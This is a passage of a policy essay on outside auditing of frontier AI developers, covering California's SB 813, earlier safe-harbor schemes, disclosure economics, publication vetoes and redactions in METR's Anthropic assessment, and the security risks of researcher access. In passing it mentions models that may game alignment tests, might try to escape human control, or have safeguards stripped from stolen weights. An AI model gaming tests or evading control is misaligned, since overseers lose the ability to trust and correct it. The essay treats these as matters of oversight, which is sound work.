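California considered a much larger reward. As introduced in March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that the defence would have covered both the developer of a certified model and businesses using it. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

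The committee called this "near total immunity", and McNerney agreed to replace it with a rebuttable presumption that protected developers only. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) said that a claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so such a presumption adds little, except perhaps where the claimant has almost no evidence about what the developer did. The committee also warned that the presumption could make trials more complex, and that each court day costs about $10,500 in staff.

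By January 2026, even the presumption was missing from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a trade group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

Governor Newsom signed an even milder version on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is roughly the protection that the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill, said in 2025 that developers already had, since companies could already tell a court they had met good outside standards.

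Developers will also have to wait to use it. The law takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for designating expert auditors. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. California has therefore set up much of the system for audits, but developers must find their own reasons to use it.

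### Protection for the people who do the checking

McNerney's office described SB 813 as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel, which wrote the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. That description is accurate for independent evaluation in general, but the safe harbors that Bommasani and colleagues endorsed there were for third-party evaluators, and the final law contains no such protection. For developers, the report favoured softer rewards, advising policymakers to "recognize leading safety practices" and to check companies' claims independently. It expressly took no position on any particular bill.

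*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, likewise recommends that governments and developers create safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no "liability gap". The aim is to free careful evaluators from the fear of lawsuits while ensuring that an injured person still has someone to sue. The paper lists this protection as a way to increase the number of auditors, and relies on insurance and public contracts to persuade developers to hire them.

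The condition protects researchers less well when there is no agreed best practice. Unlike a financial auditor, a university team trying a new way to get past a model's safeguards may have no published standard to follow. A rule based on conduct, like the list in the EU Code, would suit that team better than one based on professional standards.

Other bills in 2026 mostly did not offer developers anything in return for outside scrutiny. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, and a federal draft called the Great American AI Act. Both would require large developers to hire outside auditors and give them the materials they need, and the committee mentions no legal protection in return. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The antitrust exemption that Senators Schiff and Banks proposed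 is closer to a trade, but it rewards sharing information or testing with other organisations and does not require developers to admit researchers.

### Pilots, hospitals and Ohio businesses

American law has three older bargains of this kind, and the one in aviation has lasted longest. In December 1974 an airliner flying to Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports.

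A pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if they have had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA still records the violation. Accidents, crimes and incompetence don't qualify. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA may not use reports as evidence against the people who sent them, except for information about accidents and crimes.

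NASA has received well over 1.5 million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Its staff use the reports to warn the FAA and airlines about hazards such as confusing charts. Nobody can say how many accidents this prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. But the volume of reports shows that people will admit mistakes to an intermediary if they trust it and get something in return.

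The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers hospitals confidentiality rather than reduced penalties. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, which studies errors from many hospitals. The analysis then becomes privileged, which means that a patient who sues generally can't obtain it or use it in court. The patient's own medical records stay available.

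In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59 percent of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, worked with such an organisation, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. That is good take-up for a voluntary scheme, but these findings do not measure whether fewer patients were harmed. A national database to combine the reports did not open until 2019, fourteen years after the Act. Courts have also limited the privilege. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use it to withhold incident reports that patients had a right to see under the state's constitution.

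A similar privilege for AI research would stop an injured person from using a researcher's warning to prove that the developer knew about a danger. But it would also keep the public from reading the warning, so the developer would lose much of the credibility that independent findings add (B in the first section's comparison).

Ohio's data breach law is the closest to SB 813's original form. Since November 2018, it has given businesses an affirmative defence against claims that poor security caused a breach. The business must have had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The program can be simpler for a small business than for a large one. If the framework changes, the business has a year to update its program.

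Several other states have copied parts of Ohio's defence, but courts have rarely tested it, and there is little evidence on whether Ohio businesses became more secure. Ohio's law doesn't require an outside audit. A business can assess itself, and it has to defend that assessment in court only if someone sues.

### The cheapest way to qualify

The aviation scheme has an advantage over the others because the easiest way to qualify for protection gives the FAA close to what it wanted. A pilot who wants only the protection will send the shortest acceptable report, but NASA still learns from it what happened. A hospital, by contrast, can earn the privilege by reporting an error it never fixes. In Ohio, the easiest way to qualify is to write a security program that matches the framework and follow it just closely enough to hold up at trial.

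The least an AI developer can do to get legal credit for an audit depends on how the law describes the audit. Under SB 813, it is relevant that an audit "has been performed", and a developer could say this even if the auditor found serious problems. A court would presumably want to see the results too, and the injured person's lawyers certainly would. Still, a developer that wants only the credit has reason to ask a narrow question and choose a lenient auditor.

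Auditors may go along with this. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 of a possible "race to the bottom" in which certifiers would lower their standards to compete for customers. The final law addresses part of the problem. State-designated auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the state can end a designation over a conflict of interest. An auditor that wants repeat business still has a reason to please the company. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

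In the EU, a signatory's easiest option may be to look for an evaluator and not find one. A failed search would often be plausible. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. California trade groups went further and called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". A developer could also make a search more likely to fail by requiring qualifications or security measures that hardly any evaluators have.

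A European think tank, interface, had nevertheless recommended this kind of exemption for companies that found no qualified evaluator in a four-week search, because it expected a default requirement to draw new evaluators into the market. If that happens, the exemption should become harder to use each year. A broker could speed this up by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, which would make it hard for a company to claim that none existed.

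### Whether a safe harbor excuses harm

The main objection to developer safe harbors is that they reward developers at the expense of victims' compensation. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. Under SB 813 as introduced, the family of a pedestrian killed by one couldn't have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee also expected the defense to make companies less vigilant. A company that would lose its protection only for intentional harm has less legal risk if it doesn't look for problems, and a certified developer has little financial reason to do more than the certifier requires.

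Supporters can reply that the protection is conditional, and that a court or regulator can check the conditions after something goes wrong. Under Ohio's defence, for example, the business has to prove that its program conformed to the framework, and the other side can show that the program existed only on paper. The FAA likewise decides whether a pilot qualifies only after it has found a violation. SB 813 as introduced left too little to check, because a valid certificate would have protected the developer even if it had been careless.

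Later checking requires records, staff and a harm that can still be remedied. SB 813 helps a little with records, since designated auditors that redact their reports to the state must keep the full versions for five years. Staff are scarcer. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the chapter's lead drafters had wanted the AI safety unit to have 100. The AI Office did start quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

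A check made after a catastrophe cannot undo it, and the damages could exceed what any developer could pay. Even for smaller harms, a certificate may be out of date by the time someone gets hurt, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A safe harbor based on those findings could expire at the same time.

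The reply is therefore more convincing for some forms of credit than for others. With a reduced fine or a weak presumption, injured people can still recover their losses if the conditions were not met or were insufficient. An affirmative defence that depends only on a certificate would prevent this, so California's legislature was probably right to reject it. Public contracts avoid the problem because they reward the developer without reducing what victims can recover.

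### Whether audits crowd out other researchers

Legal credit for audits could also leave developers with less staff time for other outside researchers. Outside teams need help from a developer's own staff, as Anthropic found with METR. Suppose a developer sets aside 12 months of staff time a year for outsiders and each university team needs two months, so it can support six teams. If it then hires an auditor to earn legal credit, and the auditor needs eight months of that time, it can support only two.

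The developer could hire more staff, and a secure interface built for an auditor could later serve university researchers at little extra cost. Nobody appears to have measured whether giving auditors access helps or hinders university access overall. But the legal incentives clearly favour auditors. SB 813 gives a developer nothing for admitting a university team, and neither the Illinois bill nor the federal draft, as the Assembly committee describes them, would require a developer to admit one.

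The EU Code is the exception because it requires signatories both to arrange outside tests before release and to accept applications from evaluators afterwards. But the Code doesn't say how many evaluators are adequate, so a company could satisfy both provisions with the same few organisations. The AI Office could ask signatories how many qualified applicants they turned down and why. A broker would already have those figures, so developers would have a reason to use one. No American law yet gives them that reason.

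## Who controls the findings

A frontier developer may admit outside researchers to earn legal credit, but it must still decide what they may publish. Letting them publish freely gives up control over the findings (F in the first section's comparison), while keeping that control reduces the developer's credibility (B), because readers have less reason to trust a report that the developer could have stopped.

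### What a developer risks

An outside report can embarrass a developer without revealing any secrets if it contradicts what the developer has told the public. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without an outside reader, the public would not have learned how close the private figure was to two.

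Such contradictions can be expensive. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR's findings came out as Anthropic prepared for what could be the largest public share offering ever.

Outside researchers can also be wrong. A team with a few weeks' access may misread an internal chart, and a later correction may reach fewer people than the original report. Even an accurate report can do harm if it describes a flaw before the developer has fixed it.

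OpenAI tried to address the timing problem in a document published on September 22, 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document names four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work. Developers would get time to fix problems before findings are published and could request redactions, while assessors should be able to "reach their own conclusions" about OpenAI's safeguards. Time for fixes is reasonable, but a developer that can keep asking for more can delay a report until it no longer matters. A fixed deadline, like the 30 business days in the EU Code, prevents this.

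### What a veto costs

A publication veto protects a developer from all of these risks. How much it reduces credibility depends on what readers know about the reports the developer blocks.

Suppose readers think a developer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an assessor gives favourable reports on 90 percent of safe developers and 20 percent of unsafe ones. A reader who sees a favourable report should then put the probability that the developer is safe at 82 percent, up from 50 percent.

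If the reader knows that the developer hired only one assessor and that the assessor wrote honestly, the developer's power to veto a bad report doesn't change this figure, because the developer didn't veto this report. But if the developer could have secretly hired three assessors and published only the best result, an unsafe developer would have a 49 percent chance of getting at least one favourable report, and the reader's estimate should fall to 67 percent.

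A veto can also change what assessors write. If an assessor softens half of its unfavourable reports into favourable ones to get them published, the estimate falls to 61 percent, even with only one assessor.

A developer can make unpublished reports easier to notice by announcing each assessment before it begins, as OpenAI did with its four pilots. But announcements don't prevent softened wording. For that, the developer has to give up its veto, and the assessor has to believe it won't lose future work over an unwelcome report.

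### Four developers and the meaning of silence

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will reveal their quality even without a law requiring it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that if buyers assume the worst about a seller that discloses nothing, almost every seller does better by disclosing.

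Suppose four developers have safety records worth 100, 70, 40 and 10, and the public values each silent developer at the average for all silent developers. If all four are silent, the public values each at 55, so the developers with records of 100 and 70 gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining two is 25, so the developer with 40 also discloses. That leaves only the last developer silent, so the public correctly values it at 10 and it gains nothing from its silence.

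Now suppose disclosure reduces a developer's gain by 20, perhaps because it takes staff time and gives rivals useful information. The best developer discloses, because it keeps 80. The second would keep only 50, less than the average of 55 for all four, so at first it prefers silence. But once the best developer has disclosed, the average of the other three drops to 40, and the second discloses too. The third stays silent alongside the worst developer, because it gets 25 that way and would keep only 20 if it disclosed.

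| Record | Choice if disclosure is free | Developer's result | Choice if disclosure costs 20 | Developer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Discloses | 100 | Discloses | 80 |
| 70 | Discloses | 70 | Discloses | 50 |
| 40 | Discloses | 40 | Silent | 25 |
| 10 | Silent | 10 | Silent | 25 |

The public now overvalues the worst developer by 15 and undervalues the third by the same amount. The third developer would disclose if it received regulatory credit worth more than 5, and its disclosure would also expose the fourth.

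### Where the argument fails

The assumption that disclosure is free is the one that most obviously fails. Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) both showed that disclosure costs let weaker sellers stay silent. Verrecchia studied the cost that worries AI developers most, the harm from rivals using what a company reveals. When investors know a company faces this cost, they can't tell whether it is silent because its news is bad or because its news is valuable to competitors.

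The argument also assumes that everyone knows the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that a company with bad news can hide among companies that have no news. If disclosure is free again and the example includes a fifth developer that nobody has assessed and that the public values at 55, the best three developers still disclose. But the public can't distinguish the worst developer from the unassessed one, so it values both at 32.5, and the worst developer gains 22.5 by staying silent.

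Dye's result also gives a developer a reason never to allow an assessment. Similarly, according to a summary by pulseaugur, METR acknowledged in a note on what companies should disclose about risk that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers can be vague but can't lie, and buyers assume the worst that a vague statement allows. Such a buyer would have taken Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean just under two, which was close to the company's private estimate. Real audiences are more trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in a laboratory experiment that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021).

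Milgrom's argument also holds only if people agree about which news is good. Evidence that AI has doubled the speed of a developer's research may alarm someone who fears losing control of AI and please someone thinking of buying the developer's shares. If the developer withholds such evidence, neither can easily guess what it shows.

The public can't reliably reward developers for openness or identify the worst ones by their silence. How much outsiders learn depends largely on the contracts that researchers sign.

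### What the contracts allow

The excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 allowed an assessor testing a model before release to publish for non-commercial purposes, but only after OpenAI had approved the text in writing. OpenAI said that it checked publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, so its review could affect both which facts appeared and how an assessor described a result.

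The definition of confidential information included results from any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date. If OpenAI cancelled a model after a test went badly, the results would stay confidential. The definition also covered the contract's terms. Another, more permissive excerpt let researchers publish non-commercial work on publicly available models without written approval. Most confidentiality under that excerpt ended after two years, but trade secrets stayed protected for as long as they remained secret.

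OpenAI doesn't seem to have used these powers heavily in the one case where an assessor has listed the changes. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions to METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and thought this kind of review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

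EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's October 2026 terms with METR allow METR to publish its findings, and that Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can still redact sensitive information in categories defined in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

OpenAI's November 2026 terms with Transluce also replace the veto with narrower controls. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Although these are only requests, Transluce describes the redactions as a restriction that could limit the evidence it shares, so it probably doesn't expect to refuse many.

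| | OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | OpenAI's pilots, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a report | OpenAI, by withholding written approval | Nobody, according to Anthropic | Transluce has editorial control |
| What the developer can remove | Confidential information, defined broadly | Material in predefined categories, as judged by Anthropic | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
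| Results on unreleased models | Confidential until the model's release | Publishable unless a category covers them | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Describing the limits | The contract's terms are themselves confidential | METR's policy is to report redactions that affect its findings | Transluce can say if restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Other terms | One excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years | Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Official statements about informal remarks, and appeal to a board committee |

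The attestation term, which covers official statements, gives an assessor something firmer to cite than an employee's informal remark. It also lets OpenAI correct an employee's mistake or replace a frank answer with a more careful one. The difference between official statements and informal remarks matters most to Apollo, because OpenAI limits which of its employees Apollo's staff can talk to.

The board committee that hears appeals from Transluce will also receive its complete findings, including anything left out of the public version, so the committee can notice if OpenAI's staff remove something important. But the committee's members belong to the organisation they oversee, and the terms Transluce has described don't require them to tell the public what they read.

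The ban on publishing results from internal-only models may be the most restrictive term. Transluce will study at least one such model, and a new kind of misbehaviour is likely to appear in these models first. If OpenAI never releases the model, the public may never hear of the misbehaviour.

### The November assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, shows how much a developer can withhold from the public even when it has no veto. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, starting on August 12, with a combined workload equal to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Their central conclusion was that Anthropic was probably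 improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items included key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

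The published evidence relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A sceptic could use these figures to argue that little had changed. METR's reply depends partly on evidence it couldn't publish, and Brinsa quotes its admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

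The published case would have been weaker still without access to unreleased models' scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the internal models made that reading untenable. METR could not have published those models' scores under the terms Transluce accepted from OpenAI.

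Despite the redactions, METR reached conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR had also kept control of an unfavourable review in May. Its criticisms included that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". When METR published its updated review, it recommended that people read the original instead. Anthropic could correct its report, but readers could still see METR's criticisms.

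### Whether October's terms applied

Going by the published wording, Anthropic's redaction rights in November were broader than those reported in October, which covered only material in defined categories. The November wording let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", which covers almost everything a visitor learns inside a company.

The most likely explanation is that the work began under an older agreement. METR's team started on August 12, a month before Amodei promised employee-like access and two months before Anthropic announced that METR's embedded team had begun. If so, the November assessment is a poor test of the October terms. The first good test will be a report on work that started under those terms.

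Narrower rights might not have saved much of the evidence, though. When Anthropic explained its approach in October, it cited information about computing power and training as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. Measures of research progress and details of bottlenecks could easily fall into that category, and Anthropic decides whether they do. The new wording should help more with information that is merely awkward, such as a private estimate that is hard to reconcile with a public one, because Anthropic would have to name a category that covers the estimate in order to withhold it.

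### The case for public evidence

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. In Cotra's view, readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but should not also have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

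OpenAI's September principles put safety cases first among the things outside assessors should examine. A safety case is a structured argument, built from specific claims, that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Cotra, replying to the general idea and not to OpenAI's document, said that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. Given this, Cotra thinks evaluators are most useful when they produce new evidence for others to examine.

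She expects public evidence to help in three ways. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they can't easily discuss in private for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster development, could join the debate over safety standards. And the public could judge the evaluators, because careless or overly friendly evaluators are easier to spot when reports lay out their evidence and methods.

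Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code. Cotra works for METR, which would gain influence if companies accepted her argument. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the third benefit would also expose METR to more criticism.

Developers have a serious argument for redactions. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a commercial concern, but it is also a safety concern for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, as Amodei says he does. If Anthropic published what was holding back its research and how it planned to fix that, its rivals might go faster. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder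 to check but defended them on these grounds. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the report would not have been released otherwise.

The two sides are mostly talking about different information, so they disagree less than they seem to. The first benefit Cotra describes concerns safety work, such as a company's methods for training models to behave or for monitoring them. A developer that keeps these methods from its rivals leaves everyone less safe. The evidence missing from the November report was largely about how to make models more capable, and a rival that copied it might make the problem worse.

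Cotra's second and third benefits are harder to reconcile with the redactions. Outside scientists can't join a debate about how fast AI is speeding up its own development if the best evidence is secret. They also can't tell whether METR read that evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The developers' argument is also stronger for some of the missing evidence than for the rest. A rival could use a detailed account of a bottleneck to decide where to put its researchers. A rival would learn much less from an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving, because it doesn't describe the methods, though the estimate might still show that a certain kind of research is producing results. Outsiders can't judge which redactions went too far, because METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked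 it to remove.

### What a right to describe redactions restores

The right to describe redactions is most useful when few have been made. METR's May 2026 report on four developers used a similar division of control. Each company received a private report and approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposted METR's description. At the top of the public report, METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This statement can reassure readers who know that METR would have disclosed any other important redactions.

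The November notice offers no such reassurance, but it helps readers judge how far to discount the report. Readers who trust METR's judgment can accept that research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, while sceptics can rely on the published benchmark figures and their wide range. Without the notice, both groups would have assumed that the published figures were METR's main evidence, and the sceptics would have thought METR's case weaker than METR believed it to be.

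The notice also prompted a letter to Anthropic about the redactions, sent on November 27 by Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne could hardly have asked about the redactions if METR had not been allowed to mention them. Anthropic had to defend them in public, and a developer that expects such questions may redact a little less.

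Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions makes them only slightly more credible. A company would normally object to a damaging finding that its own data contradicted, so the hidden evidence is less likely to conflict with the conclusions. But this finding also suited Anthropic in some respects, because it supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down and gave investors evidence that the company's research was speeding up.

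A note about redactions also can't cover evidence that an assessor never received. Midway through METR's work, before it had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Readers know about this only because METR chose to report it, and they can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data.

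Developers can leave evidence out of their own reports without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report did contain redactions, which METR judged justified on balance, so a reader who only counted redactions would have thought the February report was more open.

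Assessors must also be willing to use their right to criticise redactions. METR noted that this willingness could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR is well known and funded by donations, so it can risk annoying a developer more easily than a new assessor that depends on the same few companies for all its work.

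A notice can't fully restore credibility, because independent checking requires someone else to see the evidence. In its note on disclosure, METR suggested sharing sensitive material in tiers, with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full November report, by subpoena if necessary. Less confrontationally, Anthropic could show the redacted evidence to a few scientists with no ties to METR or any AI company, under the same confidentiality rules, and let them say publicly whether they agree with METR's reading and whether each redaction fits the reason given for it. A broker would be well placed to choose the scientists, since a panel that Anthropic picked itself would raise the same doubts.

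Someone outside the company could also decide disputes over what falls into a redaction category. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their independence. In that proposal, it could offer to give up its power to decide these disputes.

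## Trade secrets and security

Redaction keeps a secret out of a published report, but by then an outsider has already seen it and might copy it, lose it or pass it on. This exposure is S in the first section's comparison. It depends on what the outsider can see and on how many people and computer systems handle that information.

### What could escape

A model's weights are usually the most valuable thing a developer could lose, because anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. A rival might gain almost as much from the training methods, which would help it build its next model. The developer could also lose the architecture (the design of the network, including its size), test results for models it hasn't released, and customers' conversations.

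In their January 2026 paper on dangerous capability evaluations, Charnock and colleagues define three access levels. AL1 gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information, but unlike users of a public chat window, they can query early checkpoints and versions without safety training, read the chain of thought and switch off filters. AL2 adds grey-box access, including next-word probabilities and fine-tuning, and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. AL3 gives access to all the activations and gradients, a breakdown of the training data and the full internal test reports.

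The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, used these levels in a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. The matrix appears in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts and had support from Google. The table combines the two papers.

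| What could escape | Shallowest level that exposes it | Relevant RUSI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | AL3 for a direct copy, AL1 for an imitation | Theft: high if outsiders can read the model's internals, medium if they can only query it |
| Architecture | AL2, because next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size | Accidental exposure: high if outsiders can read the internals |
| Training methods | AL2 for an outline, AL3 for the details | Rebuilding the model's abilities: high if outsiders see training data |
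| Unreleased results | AL1 | Accidental exposure: high if outsiders hold evaluation data |
| Customer data | Outside the three levels | None |

A rival can use a developer's public product to collect its model's answers and train an imitation on them, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this, and the allegation did not involve special access. A developer would face this risk even if it turned away every researcher, so it should count only the extra risk that researchers add.

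An assessor who reads usage logs or monitoring records may well see customer data, for which neither paper has a category. The developer may therefore need separate privacy rules even for an assessor with shallow access to the model.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings also leave out how likely an attack is and how much it would cost, so a developer can't use them to calculate an expected loss.

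The closest precedent is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent after Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The leak was possible because the researchers received copies, which they would not need if they worked through an interface. Charnock and colleagues do not list copies of the weights among what an evaluator gets at AL3, but RUSI's version of the level includes the weights. A developer that relied on RUSI's version could overestimate what it has to hand over.

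A developer can also offer deep access to a model while saying little about how it made the model. The university team in the first section wanted to record activations for two months but needed no training data or internal reports, so its project would have directly revealed little about the developer's training methods. White-box access is still somewhat risky, because a determined evaluator might use activations and gradients to work out parts of the model.

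### Why trade-secret law rewards restriction

American federal law protects information as a trade secret if the information is valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets sets a similar test.

Nobody certifies trade secrets in advance, so a court usually examines the owner's precautions only after a leak, when the owner sues and the defendant looks for signs of carelessness. A developer that let in 200 researchers with weak controls would be easier to accuse of carelessness than one that let in nobody. The court would not weigh the value of the research against the weak controls. A cautious company lawyer therefore has good reason to recommend fewer researchers and more limited access.

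Companies can still share trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection, as they do when they share designs with suppliers. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an owner loses its right by disclosing a secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The owner may also lose protection if a recipient's duty of confidentiality expires while the information is still valuable, which helps explain why OpenAI's 2025 terms exempted trade secrets from their two-year limit.

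Developers also need contracts because American trade-secret law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. A researcher who inferred a model's size from its next-word probabilities might not have broken that law, so a developer that wants to prevent this has to prohibit it in the access agreement.

An intermediary promises the developer confidentiality, and each researcher then makes the same promise to the intermediary. If the intermediary forgets to get a researcher's signature, that researcher may have no duty to keep the secret. But a careful intermediary could strengthen the developer's position in court, because signed agreements, screening records and access logs are evidence of reasonable measures to protect the secret.

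A developer has more to gain from preventing a leak than from winning a lawsuit over it. The defendant may have too little money to cover the loss, and a court can't make a training method secret again once every rival knows it.

### 200 researchers or ten staff

Suppose a developer admits 200 researchers to its in-house program, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking something in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If an intermediary's ten staff do the work instead, at the same individual risk, the chance is about 1 percent.

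The developer must then add the chance that someone breaks into the intermediary. If that chance is about 17 percent a year, the two routes are equally risky. If it is lower, a leak is less likely with the intermediary.

This result depends on keeping the 200 researchers away from the secrets. A contracted assessor does that by running the tests itself, and a broker can do it by running researchers' code and returning only the results. If the broker passes on the same access, 210 people could leak the secrets instead of 200.

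| Arrangement | Chance of a leak by a person | Break-even chance of a breach at the intermediary |
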